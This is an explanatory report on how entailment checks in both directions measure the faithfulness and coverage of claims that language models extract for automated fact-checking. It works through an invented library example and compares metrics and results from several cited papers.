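# Entailment-based coverage and faithfulness metrics for extracted claim sets

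## Why extracted claims are checked for entailment in both directions

Claim extraction is a step in automated fact-checking. A program, today usually a prompted language model, rewrites each sentence of a text as a set of short claims that a second program can check one at a time. A single verdict on a chatbot's answer is not much help if three of its forty facts are wrong, so the system retrieves evidence for each claim from Wikipedia or a web search and decides whether the evidence supports it. FActScore, a 2023 metric that several later systems build on, is the percentage of a text's claims that the evidence supports.

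Entailment-based metrics test the extraction step by comparing the claims with the source sentence they were extracted from. Roughly, one text entails another if a reader who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. The metrics check entailment in both directions. Faithfulness is the share of claims that the source sentence, read in context, entails. Coverage is the degree to which the claims together entail the content of the source sentence.

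### How extraction corrupts a factuality score

FActScore is a percentage of claims, but people use it to rate the text or the model that wrote it. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) object that this attributes all the error to the writing model, although some can come from the extractor. They applied several extraction methods to the same biographies, which twelve language models had written about 500 people, and the scores changed with the method.

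An extractor can omit some of the source's content, so that it is neither stated in any claim nor implied by the claims together, and the fact-checker never checks it. Wanner and colleagues use the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was English and was not a food critic. But if an extractor returns only the claim that he was a mathematician, the sentence scores 100%, because the only claim checked is true.

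The other fault is distortion, a claim whose content the source does not entail. It is harder to notice, because the claim does get a verdict; the verdict just doesn't belong to the source. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, gives the case of a generated biography of the American actor Lanny Flaherty, with December 18, 1949 as his date of birth. The right date is July 27, 1942. Suppose that the extractor, whose training data may well include the right date, writes that Flaherty was born on July 27, 1942. The fact-checker finds evidence for this and marks the claim as supported. That is the right verdict on the claim and the wrong one on the biography, which now looks accurate because the extractor silently repaired it. (Huang's running text swaps the two dates by mistake.)

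If a text has ten facts, eight of them true, its score should be 80%. If the extractor drops one of the false facts, eight claims out of nine pass and the score is 89%. If it corrects one, as in the Flaherty case, nine out of ten pass and the score is 90%. Mistakes on the true facts lower the score. Dropping one gives seven out of nine, or 78%, and garbling one into a falsehood gives seven out of ten, or 70%. Nobody can tell from the final percentage which of these mistakes happened, or whether several cancelled out.

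Some extractors make such mistakes considerably more often than others. In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to check the claims that GPT-3.5 had extracted from 700 Wikipedia sentences. The workers judged 97.7% of the claims faithful and found nothing missing for 92.3% of the sentences. About a third of the errors were fairly trivial, such as ignoring a parenthesis.

Some recent checks look even better. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors checked 410 claims by hand and found one factual error relative to the source. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a fact-checking pipeline for veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of the 120 passages examined. Five were slight shifts of meaning, and none were omissions. Correcting the faulty extractions changed the scores by an average of 0.07 in the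 affected passages, or 0.006 across all 120. Both samples are small, however, and the people who built the systems did the checking.

Measuring only faithfulness can favor the extractor that leaves out the most information. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) ran four extraction methods on the same model, GPT-4o. The share of claims that the source entailed ranged from 89.1% for DnD to 99.2% for VeriScore. But VeriScore's claims conveyed 56.1% of the checkable pieces of information in the sentences, the lowest figure of the four, while DnD's conveyed 92.2%, the highest.

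### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Both checks use natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling how one text, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if a reader who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true, contradiction if they would conclude it is false, and neutral if they would conclude neither.

An invented example will serve from here on. A short text about a town has these two sentences:

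*The Harrow Street library served the east side of the town. It opened in 1998 and closed in 2009 because the roof leaked.*

The second sentence is the source sentence, and the first is context that shows what "it" refers to. With the source as premise, the hypothesis "The Harrow Street library closed in 2009" is labeled entailment, "The Harrow Street library closed in 2011" is labeled contradiction, and "The Harrow Street library had a reading room" is labeled neutral. The labels follow an ordinary reader's judgment rather than strict logic, so "The Harrow Street library was open in 2003" also counts as entailed, even though the library could have shut for a year and reopened.

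Entailment is not symmetric, so a check in one direction can't replace a check in the other. For example, a source might give a library's opening date, describe a fault in its roof, and report that it closed in 2009. The source entails the claim that the library closed in 2009, but that claim alone doesn't entail the other details. Testing whether the source entails each claim finds distortions, and testing whether the claims, joined into one text, entail the source finds omissions. Hosseini, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and Domain-General Abstractive Proposition Segmentation*, chose NLI for their metrics because entailment one way amounts to support and entailment both ways amounts to equivalence in meaning.

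In either direction, a neutral label counts as a failure, just as a contradiction does. If a claim mentions a reading room that the source does not, it adds information even though nothing in the source contradicts it. Kamoi and colleagues note that a typical NLI dataset uses the neutral label both for hypotheses that the premise partly supports and for those it does not support at all. This matters little for a short claim, but when a long source sentence is checked against a set of claims, a set that lacks one detail gets the same label as a set that lacks nearly everything.

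The model that gives these labels, the judge, also makes mistakes. The verdicts on the library sentence below are the ones a careful reader would give.

### Entailment by the source is not truth

Whether the source entails a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. In the Flaherty case, the biography entails the false claim that he was born on December 18, 1949, so that claim is faithful, while the true claim that he was born on July 27, 1942 is unfaithful because the biography does not entail it. A good extractor has to pass the false date on, because detecting the error is the fact-checker's job. Wanner and colleagues divide the work in the same way, and add that even the fact-checker only compares a claim with another text. If that text is a volume of detective stories, the fact-checker ought to accept that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, even though he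 is fictional.

The literature sometimes blurs factual correctness with support from the source. Huang requires each claim to be "factually correct, substantiated by the original text", which combines the two conditions. When the source is wrong about a fact, no claim about that fact can meet both. Huang's formula for the metric uses only the second condition, measuring the share of claims that the source entails, which is what a test of extraction needs.

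### Four ways to extract the library sentence

Here are four claim sets that an extractor might return for the library sentence, with the correct verdict in each direction.

| Set | Claims | Does the source entail each claim? | Do the claims together entail the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The Harrow Street library opened in 1998. / The Harrow Street library closed in 2009. / The roof of the Harrow Street library leaked. | Yes, 3 of 3 | No: the causal link is missing |
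| B | The Harrow Street library opened in 1998. / The Harrow Street library closed in 2009 because its roof leaked. | Yes, 2 of 2 | Yes |
| C | The Harrow Street library opened in 1998. / The Harrow Street library was demolished in 2009. | No, 1 of 2 | No: the closure and the leaking roof are missing |
| D | The Harrow Street library opened in 1998 and closed in 2009 because the roof leaked. | Yes, 1 of 1 | Yes |

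Set A leaves out the "because" that links the leak to the closure. Its three claims include both dates and the roof, so comparing their words with the source's would reveal almost no gap. A reader may well guess that the leak had something to do with the closure, but can accept all three claims and still believe that the library closed for some other reason. Checking the claims one by one will not reveal the omission, because it does not lie in any single claim.

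The second claim in set C is a distortion. Its label is neutral rather than contradiction because a library can close and be demolished in the same year. The demolition claim also doesn't entail the missing claim about the closure, since the building might have stood empty for years before 2009.

Set B passes both checks, but the second check has to take its claims jointly because neither entails the source sentence alone. Set D also passes both checks. It is accurate, but it only repeats the source sentence with the library's name in place of the pronoun, without extracting anything.

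Now suppose that the council in fact closed the library in 2009 to save money, that the leaking roof had nothing to do with it, and that the building is still standing. The source sentence is then partly false, and a perfect fact-checker gives the four sets these scores:

- Set A scores 100%, because all three claims are true. The one false thing in the sentence, the reason for the closure, was never checked.
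- Set B scores 50%, and the claim that fails is the one with the mistake in it.
- Set C also scores 50%, but the claim that fails is about a demolition that the source doesn't mention.
- Set D scores 0%. The verdict is right, and of no help to anyone who wants to know which part of the sentence is wrong.

Sets B and C get the same score, and only a comparison with the source can distinguish them. Either check would be enough here, since C fails both, but some sets fail only one. Set A fails only the coverage check. If set B also claimed that the library had a reading room, it would fail only the faithfulness check, because it would still entail everything in the source but would include a claim that the source does not entail.

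Real extractors produce both faults. Huang prints some extractions that a language model rejected during the preparation of training data. One extraction split "Sweden is increasingly looking at waste-to-energy generation as an energy diversification strategy" into two claims, that Sweden is looking at waste-to-energy generation and that such generation counts as a diversification strategy. The claims omit "increasingly" and no longer make clear that the strategy is Sweden's. Another extraction turned "She held a role under John Major" into the claim that she held a role in government. The model rejected this as unfaithful, and strictly it is, since the sentence doesn't mention government. But many readers who know that Major was the British prime minister would draw the same conclusion. Any definition based on what a reader would conclude will have some borderline cases like this.

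### Names for the two checks

Other papers use much the same checks under different names. The table also includes *JointCQ* (2025), which detects false statements in generated text and uses both checks to filter its claims, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which scores each claim for faithfulness and each claim set for coverage.

| Work | Name for faithfulness | Name for coverage |
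|---|---|---|
| Kamoi and colleagues | correctness | completeness |
| Huang | correctness | completeness |
| Wanner and colleagues | coherence | coverage |
| Hosseini and colleagues | support, measured as precision | comprehensiveness, measured as recall |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | entailment | coverage |
| *JointCQ* | entailment | coverage |
| *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* | faithfulness | recall |
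| *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* | faithfulness | coverage |

The equivalences are approximate. Metropolitansky and Larson count only the source's verifiable content toward coverage, as does *JointCQ*, so leaving out an opinion does not reduce coverage.

The terms "precision" and "recall" need the most care. Hosseini and colleagues use "precision" to mean support by the source, whereas FActScore's "factual precision" means support by outside evidence. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking the claims in peer reviews, uses "faithfulness" in its usual sense but calculates precision and recall against a reference set of claims. Three extractors in that benchmark had nearly equal precision (0.87 to 0.89), but their recall ranged from 0.54 to 0.76.

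## Checking that the source entails each claim

To measure faithfulness, an evaluator gives the judge one claim at a time and averages the verdicts. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the premise. It can be the source sentence alone, the source sentence with some context, or the whole passage.
2. Take one extracted claim as the hypothesis.
3. Run the judge. A fine-tuned NLI classifier gives a probability of entailment, while a prompted language model usually gives only a label.
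4. If there is a probability, either keep it or compare it with a threshold, so that (say) anything from 0.5 up counts as entailed.
5. Do the same for the other claims and take the average.

Hosseini and colleagues keep the probability and use the whole passage as the premise. For a passage *t* from which the extractor has produced *k′* claims, *q*₁ to *q*ₖ′, the formula is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{k'}\sum_{i=1}^{k'} \text{NLI}(t, q_i)$$

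where NLI(*t*, *q*ᵢ) is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, for whether *t* entails *q*ᵢ. They call the result reference-free precision, because it needs no gold claims. (The paper prints *k*, the number of gold claims, under the line. This must be a slip, since an extractor that returned six faithful claims where the gold set had five would score 120%.)

The choice in step 4 can change the score substantially. If the judge gives the three claims of set A probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.55, their average is 83%. With a threshold of 0.5 all three claims pass and the score is 100%; with a threshold of 0.9 only two pass and it is 67%. The average is also hard to interpret, because a probability of 0.55 means that the judge is unsure, not that the source supports 55% of the claim. *ReqGenX* (2026), which splits old software requirements documents into single statements, reports both kinds of figure.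 The median support score was typically between 0.96 and 0.99, and for most combinations of model and dataset fewer than 3% of the statements lacked support.

A yes-or-no verdict covers the whole claim, however much it contains. Metropolitansky and Larson have their judge list every piece of information in a claim and accept it only if the source entails all of them. This makes the score depend on how finely the extractor splits information into claims. If an extractor invents the detail that the Harrow Street library was once a chapel and puts it in set D's single long claim, the score is 0 out of 1. If it adds the same detail to set A as a fourth claim, the score is 3 out of 4.

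### Averaging per claim or per sentence

When a text has several sentences, an evaluator can take the average in step 5 over all the claims at once, or score each sentence separately and average those scores.

Suppose an extractor returns one claim for the first sentence of the library text and three for the second, and one of the four is a distortion. The pooled score is 75% whichever claim it is. If it is the only claim from the first sentence, the two sentences score 0% and 100%, and the per-sentence average is 50%. If it is one of the three claims from the second sentence, the sentences score 100% and 67%, and the average is 83%.

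Pooling claims across sentences shows how often the fact-checker will receive a bad claim, but it gives more weight to sentences that the extractor splits into more claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* instead averages within each sentence in a human evaluation of 429 sentences, where the annotators did not know which extractor produced each claim.

Averaging per sentence requires deciding how to treat sentences that yield no claims. In Metropolitansky and Larson's experiments, VeriScore returned at least one claim for 40.4% of sentences, and SAFE, another extractor, for 98.7%. If the evaluator skips sentences without claims, the two extractors' averages describe very different parts of the text, but scoring those sentences as 100% lets an extractor raise its average by returning no claims.

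### How much text to put in the premise

The narrowest premise is the source sentence alone. Metropolitansky and Larson first tried this with a standard NLI classifier, which rejected many good claims. One source sentence read "However, it was not implemented until 1998", and the extracted claim was "The programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998." The classifier labeled the pair neutral. This label was correct for that premise, because the sentence doesn't show that "it" is Plankalkül or that Plankalkül is a programming language, and both facts are in the sentence before it.

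The library sentence has the same problem. On its own, "It opened in 1998 and closed in 2009 because the roof leaked" entails "It closed in 2009" but not "The Harrow Street library closed in 2009". If the premise is only that sentence, the decontextualised claim fails the entailment check even though a fact-checker can use it, and the claim that passes is unusable because "it" has no referent.

Metropolitansky and Larson's texts were answers to questions, so they next joined the question, the context and the source sentence into one premise. This often exceeded the classifier's limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is somewhat under 400 English words. Text over the limit must be cut, which can remove the sentence that explains a pronoun. Even when the text fitted, the classifier often struggled with claims that drew on several parts of the context. They eventually wrote a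 prompt for a large language model, which can take in far more text.

One evaluation gave the judge the same context each extractor had used. SAFE uses the whole answer to rewrite its claims, so a judge that saw only a few neighboring sentences would reject claims whose support lies further away. The drawback is that the test then differs slightly between extractors. Support for a SAFE claim can come from anywhere in the answer, while support for a VeriScore claim must come from the source sentence, the three sentences before it or the one after.

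A wide premise, by contrast, can support claims that don't come from the source sentence. Suppose that for the second library sentence an extractor returns only "The Harrow Street library served the east side of the town". With both sentences in the premise, the extractor's faithfulness is 100%, although the claim doesn't mention the opening, the closure or the roof. Metropolitansky and Larson accept this and tell the judge to pass a claim that only the context entails. This may do little harm to a factuality score over the whole text, apart from some double counting. But a claim filed under the wrong sentence will mislead anyone who wants to know which sentence of the text contains an error.

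More context also gives the judge more chances to mistake what a phrase refers to. One answer in their data listed promising areas of medicine, including digital health, under which it named telemedicine, mobile apps and a few similar things. It then said that "these technologies" could make healthcare more affordable, referring only to the items under digital health. The extracted claim credited the savings to single-cell analysis, brain mapping and six other areas from the longer list, and the language model accepted it.

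Hosseini and colleagues use a compromise when they clean their training data, which consists of news summaries that annotators had split into facts. They first look for a single sentence that entails the claim with a score of at least 0.9. If there is none, they test each sentence together with the text before it and assign the claim to the first sentence where the combined text entails it. In the library text, the claim about the east side goes to the first sentence, which entails it on its own. "The Harrow Street library opened in 1998" goes to the second, because it follows only from the first two sentences together. If nothing reaches 0.9 for a claim, they discard the whole passage. In a manual check of about 200 claims, around 2% of the assignments were wrong.

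Another safeguard would be to run the judge again on the context without the source sentence. A claim that still passes probably came from the context, unless the source sentence also states it.

*From Articles to Premises* (2026), which extracts evidence from fact-checking articles, avoids the Plankalkül problem by reversing the test. It uses the rewritten sentence as the premise and the original as the hypothesis, because a version with the context filled in should imply the original but need not follow from it. It also penalizes rewrites that copy the source, since NLI models tend to give high scores to texts that share many words. The paper calls this faithfulness, but in this report's terms it is closer to a coverage check, because it cannot detect additions. "The Harrow Street library, a former chapel, opened in 1998 and closed in 2009 because the roof leaked" would pass because it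 implies everything in the source sentence, even though "a former chapel" was added.

### DecompScore, a count of supported claims

Wanner and colleagues count the supported claims instead of calculating the proportion that are supported. Their measure, DecompScore, is the average number of claims per text that the source sentence supports, using a prompted language model to check support. An extractor that splits finely and leaves little out should produce more supported claims, so the score is meant to reward faithfulness, coverage and atomicity together.

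The count and the share give quite different rankings. The figures are averages over the biographies from all twelve language models, for four of the extraction methods. The paper introduces the "Russellian" prompt, whose examples follow Bertrand Russell's idea that complex statements break down into simple properties and relations. PredPatt splits a sentence by its grammar, and a language model then tidies up the wording.

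| Extractor | Claims per biography | Supported claims (DecompScore) | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russellian prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 96.0% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 97.2% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 86.0% |
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 98.1% |

WiCE's prompt comes first by share and last by count. PredPatt does worst by share, and some of its claims show why: from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees it produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." (The shares don't quite match the counts. For the Russellian prompt, 42.3 out of 43.5 would be 97.2%. Wanner and colleagues probably averaged the shares of separate texts, which is the difference between pooling and averaging again.)

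As a check on the language model's verdicts, they also counted the claims that an NLI classifier labeled as entailed. The two counts had a correlation of 0.9978, but this doesn't show that the two judges agreed on individual claims. The number of claims per biography more than doubles between the extractor that returns the fewest and the one that returns the most, so the counts from any two judges that accept nearly everything will rise and fall together, even if the judges reject different claims. Metropolitansky and Larson tried the same classifier with the bare sentence as premise, and it disagreed with their own labels on 32 of 80 claims.

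A count has no natural maximum, and an extractor can raise it by repeating itself. Here, paraphrased, is how FActScore's prompt split the Nash sentence:

- Nash had a natural gift for mathematics.
- He showed this natural gift early in life.
- He took a bachelor's degree in mathematics.
- He took a master's degree in the same subject.
- He took both of these degrees.
- He took both at the Carnegie Institute of Technology.
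- That institute is now Carnegie Mellon University.
- He took both at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University.
- He took both at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University, in 1948.

The source supports all nine claims, so this sentence adds nine to the count, even though the second and last claims together entail the other seven. WiCE's prompt produced four claims with the same information, which add four to the count. Wanner and colleagues noticed the overlap but object to it for a different reason, which is that it makes errors harder to locate. For example, if the date is right and the institute is wrong, the last claim still fails. They advise reading samples of the claims as well as comparing the counts. Repetition can also raise the share of claims that are supported, if the extractor repeats claims that pass and so dilutes one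 that doesn't.

They also recommend using the verdicts to delete unsupported claims before fact-checking. For the Russellian prompt, this removed 1.2 claims per biography and raised the average FActScore from 33.0% to 35.6%. After this filtering, the judge's own faithfulness score is 100% by construction, so measuring the faithfulness of the remaining claims requires a different judge or human annotators.

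### What four extractors scored

Metropolitansky and Larson report shares rather than counts. They ran their own extractor, Claimify, and three others on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, then had a language model judge about 70,000 of the resulting claims.

| Extractor | Context it uses | Claims judged | Share entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | five sentences before; in its first step also five after | 12,406 | 99.0% |
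| DnD | the paragraph | 27,717 | 89.1% |
| SAFE | none when splitting, the whole answer when rewriting | 22,786 | 96.6% |
| VeriScore | three sentences before, one after | 7,420 | 99.2% |

The difference between Claimify and VeriScore could easily be chance (p = 0.145), but the other differences are too large to be chance. Ranking the methods by number of entailed claims would reverse the order, with DnD first at about 24,700, then SAFE, then Claimify, and VeriScore last at about 7,400. The judge also rejected roughly 3,000 of DnD's claims, compared with about 60 of VeriScore's.

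The high scorers benefit from skipping sentences. Claimify extracts nothing from a sentence if it finds an ambiguity that the context doesn't resolve, so some of the sentences most likely to produce distortions don't count toward its score. VeriScore skips more than half of all sentences. However, Metropolitansky and Larson also removed nonsensical fragments, such as "Yashoda suggested the playfully", before they calculated the shares. This favors the low scorers, because over 90% of the fragments came from SAFE and DnD.

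GPT-4o did both the extracting and the judging. (The paper gives the version as gpt-4o-2020-08-06, which must be a misprint for 2024.) If the model extracts a fact that isn't in the text, it may well also judge that the text entails it. *TriQua* (2026), a later comparison of extractors, uses two judges from different model families to reduce dependence on either one.

Small differences between scores near 100% don't mean much. Hosseini and colleagues applied their formula to claims that one of them had written by hand for 20 Reddit passages, and got 98.72%. Gemini Pro, prompted with worked examples, scored 100.00% on the same passages. The model probably wasn't more faithful than the person who wrote the gold claims; a few borderline verdicts would account for the gap. In a separate study on product reviews, their judge agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of claims, yet its passage-level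 scores correlated with theirs at only 0.476. Almost every passage scored 100%, so there was very little variation to correlate.

### The two commonest distortions

Metropolitansky and Larson compared the judge's verdicts with their own on a sample and found that two kinds of mistake were most common among claims the source does not entail.

One way a claim can fail this check is by adding outside knowledge. An answer mentioned the landing of the Curiosity rover on Mars and its advanced instruments, and the extracted claim was "NASA's Curiosity rover is equipped with advanced scientific instruments." Curiosity is NASA's, but the answer doesn't mention NASA. In the library example, an extractor that happened to know the building might write "the Harrow Street public library". Such additions are easy to miss because they are often true. They can arise because an extractor has to add some context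 to make a claim understandable on its own. *TriQua* likewise notes that one extractor sometimes added too much context, including information that the source did not contain.

The other is invalid inference, where the extractor uses only what the text says but draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. One answer said that the Eiffel Tower was built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris and that some critics thought it ugly. The extracted claim was that some critics *present at the fair* thought it didn't suit the city, but the answer didn't say that the critics were there. "The roof of the Harrow Street library began to leak in 2009" is the same sort of mistake, because the roof could have leaked for years before anyone closed the building.

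GPT-4o wrongly accepted both the NASA claim and the Eiffel Tower claim. Some distortions of these kinds are therefore probably hidden in the 99%.

Their prompt also guards against two errors. If a text says that a podcast discussed how a programming tool boosts productivity, the judge must not accept the claim that the tool boosts productivity, since the text reports only the discussion. And if students have to complete 100 hours of volunteering, summer school or job training, it doesn't follow that they have to volunteer.

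### Claims that pass and still cause trouble

A vague claim passes the entailment check easily because it contains little that the source could contradict or leave out. For example, if the Harrow Street library closed in 2011 but the source sentence gives a different date, the claim "The Harrow Street library closed at some point" still follows from that sentence. A fact-checker will mark the claim as true and miss the wrong date.

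Some claims are vague only because they have lost their context. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* checked for such claims separately. Of the 410 claims, one was unfaithful, and another 13 were correct but impossible to interpret without the surrounding text. An entailment check with that text in the premise would pass those 13.

A claim can also be clear but misleading out of context. Metropolitansky and Larson give an invented example in which, on an episode of Jane Doe's podcast about electric vehicles, Doe's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulations. The extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations." Someone who has just read about the episode would accept this claim and take it to be about electric vehicles. A fact-checker given only the claim may find that Smith opposes regulation of AI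 or healthcare and mark the claim as false, although this evidence doesn't contradict the source sentence. People usually summarize a person's views this way, though one could argue that a stricter judge should reject the claim as too general.

A fact-checker can also mark a claim as supported because of evidence about the wrong person. An extractor might take a sentence that calls Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" and extract the claim that Miller has been described as an architect. A search could then turn up a John Miller who designs buildings, and the fact-checker would count that as support.

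To test how often missing context matters, Metropolitansky and Larson had a language model rewrite claims that had passed the entailment check, adding as much context as possible. They then fact-checked both versions against web search results. The two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extractor and the search engine. Missing context doesn't explain all of these differences, since two wordings of the same claim can retrieve different pages. Even so, this share is more than ten times the share of Claimify's or VeriScore's claims that failed the entailment check.

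## Checking that the claims together entail the source

To measure coverage, an evaluator reverses the test, using the claims as the premise and the source sentence as the hypothesis. The claims must be combined into one premise, because a judge should answer "entailment" only if the premise supports everything in the hypothesis, and a good claim set, like set B, spreads that content over several claims. Most sentences need more than one claim. When trained annotators split sentences from news and Wikipedia articles for *PROPSEGMENT* (Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues, 2022), around 90% of the sentences that conveyed any information contained more than one distinct unit of it.

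The joint premise is the text made by joining the claims. If it entails the source sentence and that sentence is false, then at least one claim must be false, and a perfect fact-checker will find a false claim. Set B entails the library sentence, so it had to contain a false claim when the real reason for the closure was money. Set A doesn't entail the sentence, so all its claims could be true even though the sentence is false.

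*NLI under the Microscope* (2025) uses the same logic to test whether a judge's labels are consistent. It splits each hypothesis into small statements, or atoms. If the judge labels the whole hypothesis as entailed, it should label every atom as entailed, even if the list of atoms is incomplete. If it labels the whole hypothesis as contradicted, it should label at least one atom as contradicted, but only if the atoms cover the whole hypothesis. A manual check of 70 examples, about 1% of the dataset, found at least one atom missing in 28 of them.

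### The procedure and the formula

1. Join the claims into one text, normally with just a space between them.
2. Take one sentence of the source as the hypothesis.
3. Run the judge, and keep either its probability of entailment or a yes-or-no verdict.
4. Do the same for the other sentences and take the average.

For a text with sentences *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and a joint premise *Q̄*, Hosseini and colleagues write this as

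$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{NLI}(\bar{Q}, s_j)$$

and call it reference-free recall. The average runs over source sentences, whereas the average for faithfulness runs over claims.

The completeness score in Huang's *DecMetrics* has the same form. It is a fine-tuned classifier's probability that the merged claims entail the original text. Huang treats that text as one unit whatever its length, so *n* is 1. If an extractor drops one detail from a ten-sentence answer, a perfect judge would therefore give the claims 0%, compared with 90% if each sentence were a separate hypothesis.

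For the library text, suppose that each of the four sets also includes the claim "The Harrow Street library served the east side of the town", which entails the first sentence. Sets B and D then entail both sentences and score 100%, while sets A and C entail only the first and score 50%.

Set A lacks only the causal link. It entails "It opened in 1998 and closed in 2009, and the roof leaked", and adding a fourth claim, "The Harrow Street library closed because its roof leaked", would make it entail the source sentence. Set C lacks far more but gets the same score. Distinguishing the two requires element-level coverage, which checks each piece of information in the sentence separately.

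### What gets lost between the claims

The link in set A disappeared because it belongs to neither of the facts it connects. Other kinds of content can disappear in the same way. These are invented sentences about the library:

| Content lost | Source sentence | Claims after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | The library was small but popular. | The library was small. / The library was popular. |
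| Time order | The library closed before the council repaired the roof. | The library closed. / The council repaired the roof. |
| Condition | The library will reopen if the council finds the money. | The library will reopen. / The council will find the money. |
| Attribution | An engineer said that the roof had leaked for years. | An engineer spoke about the roof. / The roof had leaked for years. |
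| Who did what | Ana and Ben ran the library and the archive respectively. | Ana and Ben each ran an institution. / The institutions were the library and the archive. |

Contrast is the least serious of these. Most readers who accept that the library was small and that it was popular will also accept that it was small but popular, so the set will probably pass. The word "but" also suggests that small libraries are usually unpopular, which would be hard to fact-check anyway.

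A lost condition tends to fail both checks. The source doesn't state outright that the library will reopen, so the claim that it will is a distortion as well as a sign of an omission. Lost attribution is similar, but whether the attribution should be kept depends on the author's intention. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to record the content of a quotation if the reader is meant to take it as fact, and to record that somebody said it if that is what the reader is meant to learn. In some sentences both apply. An extractor that follows this rule may drop "an engineer said" on purpose, and a strict judge will then fail the set.

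People lose such links too. ROSE, the dataset of news summaries that Hosseini and colleagues used for training, includes the sentence "Packs of wild boar are hunting newborn lambs in Britain, experts claim." The annotators' claims were that newborn lambs are hunted, that packs of boar are hunting in Britain, and that packs of boar are hunting, experts claim. No claim connects the boar with the lambs. (Hosseini and colleagues removed this passage from their data, but because of a different sentence.)

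Coordinated phrases can also make it unclear who did what in the source. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B." This could mean that each company had both kinds of advance, or that A had one and B the other. If the extractor uses one reading and the judge uses the other, a careful claim set can fail the entailment check.

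Losing the order of events can change the meaning of a story. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them up as a smooth narrative in the new order. In one original, a man is violent, the couple break up, and the woman later goes out with somebody else. In the shuffled version, her evening out seems to provoke the violence. They then tested whether FActScore could tell the accurate summaries from the shuffled ones. Its AUC, roughly the chance that an accurate summary outscores a shuffled one, was 50.45%, where guessing would give 50%.

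This is expected if both versions yield much the same claims. Because the versions conflict, no consistent claim set can entail both, so a coverage check with a perfect judge would detect the loss. A real judge might miss it. GPT-4o-mini's AUC was only 64.23% even when it compared the source with whole summaries, which show the order of events. It is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

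Whether splitting has to lose these links depends on what counts as a single fact. *Logician* (2019), an early neural system for extracting facts from text, requires that no fact can be divided into several valid facts, and the paper states that this rule neglects the logical connections between them. Wanner and colleagues' Russellian prompt avoids the problem by counting events among the things that a relation can join, so "The leak caused the closure" is a claim in its own right.

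*TriQua* attaches the link to the claim as a qualifier. Each fact has a core of subject, relation and object, to which the extractor can add labeled details of time, place, cause, sequence or source. Of the 3,565 facts it extracted from a set of biographies, 1,568 (44%) had at least one qualifier, as did 3,912 of 10,032 (39%) from longer answers on varied topics. These shares are an upper limit on how many facts need their qualifiers, because some qualifiers, such as one that identifies the football club Genoa as Italian, could just as well be separate claims.

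### Choices in setting up the check

**Claims from one sentence or from the whole passage.** Hosseini and colleagues join all the claims from a passage and test every sentence against them. *JointCQ* likewise gives its judge all the claims from one question and answer. This avoids penalizing an extractor that states a repeated fact only once or files a claim under the wrong sentence, and a fact-checker needs to see each fact only once. Testing each sentence against only its own claims shows more precisely where the extractor left something out, and the shorter premise leaves the judge less room for mistakes.

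**Pronouns in the hypothesis.** The claims name the Harrow Street library, but the source sentence begins with "It". A reader will normally connect the two. The bigger risk is that "it" can also match the wrong library. Suppose an extractor mixes up two libraries and writes that the Elm Road library opened in 1998 and closed in 2009 because its roof leaked. Because nothing specifies what "it" refers to, the judge may well accept that this entails the source sentence. The faithfulness check should catch the error, but coverage will look perfect.

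An evaluator can prevent this by writing "The Harrow Street library" into the hypothesis. The wording must be exact, because no faithful claim set will entail a hypothesis that says "the Harrow Street *public* library". Adding the surrounding text to the joint premise would be worse, since it could supply information missing from the claims. If a later sentence mentioned that the leak had forced the library to close, set A would pass.

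Readers take the order of sentences as a hint about time and cause, which is how the shuffled stories mislead them. Set A could go to the judge in this order: "The Harrow Street library opened in 1998. The roof of the Harrow Street library leaked. The Harrow Street library closed in 2009." A judge could easily infer that the leak caused the closure. The fact-checker gets the claims one at a time and never sees their order, so the set shouldn't get credit for anything the judge infers from that order.

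Huang trains a classifier to ignore the order of the claims. The positive examples are complete claim sets in shuffled order, and the negative examples are sets with some claims removed. This should teach the classifier to notice a missing claim. It may not help with set A, where every fact is present and only the link between two of them is missing. An easier precaution is to run the judge on several random orders and see whether the verdict changes.

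Huang presents the entailment probability as a finer measure than a yes-or-no label, but here too it measures only the judge's confidence, not how much of the source the claims cover. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a review sentence that mentions the low price of some e-books and how fast they download. A claim set with only the price scores 0, although it conveys about half of the sentence.

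A binary verdict is easy to interpret, but it becomes stricter as the hypothesis gets longer. In the human evaluation for *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, annotators gave one yes-or-no verdict on completeness per sentence, while *JointCQ* gives one verdict for a whole answer. If an extractor fully covers 95% of sentences and its failures are independent, a ten-sentence answer has about a 60% chance of passing (0.95¹⁰).

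### Coverage of prompted and trained extractors

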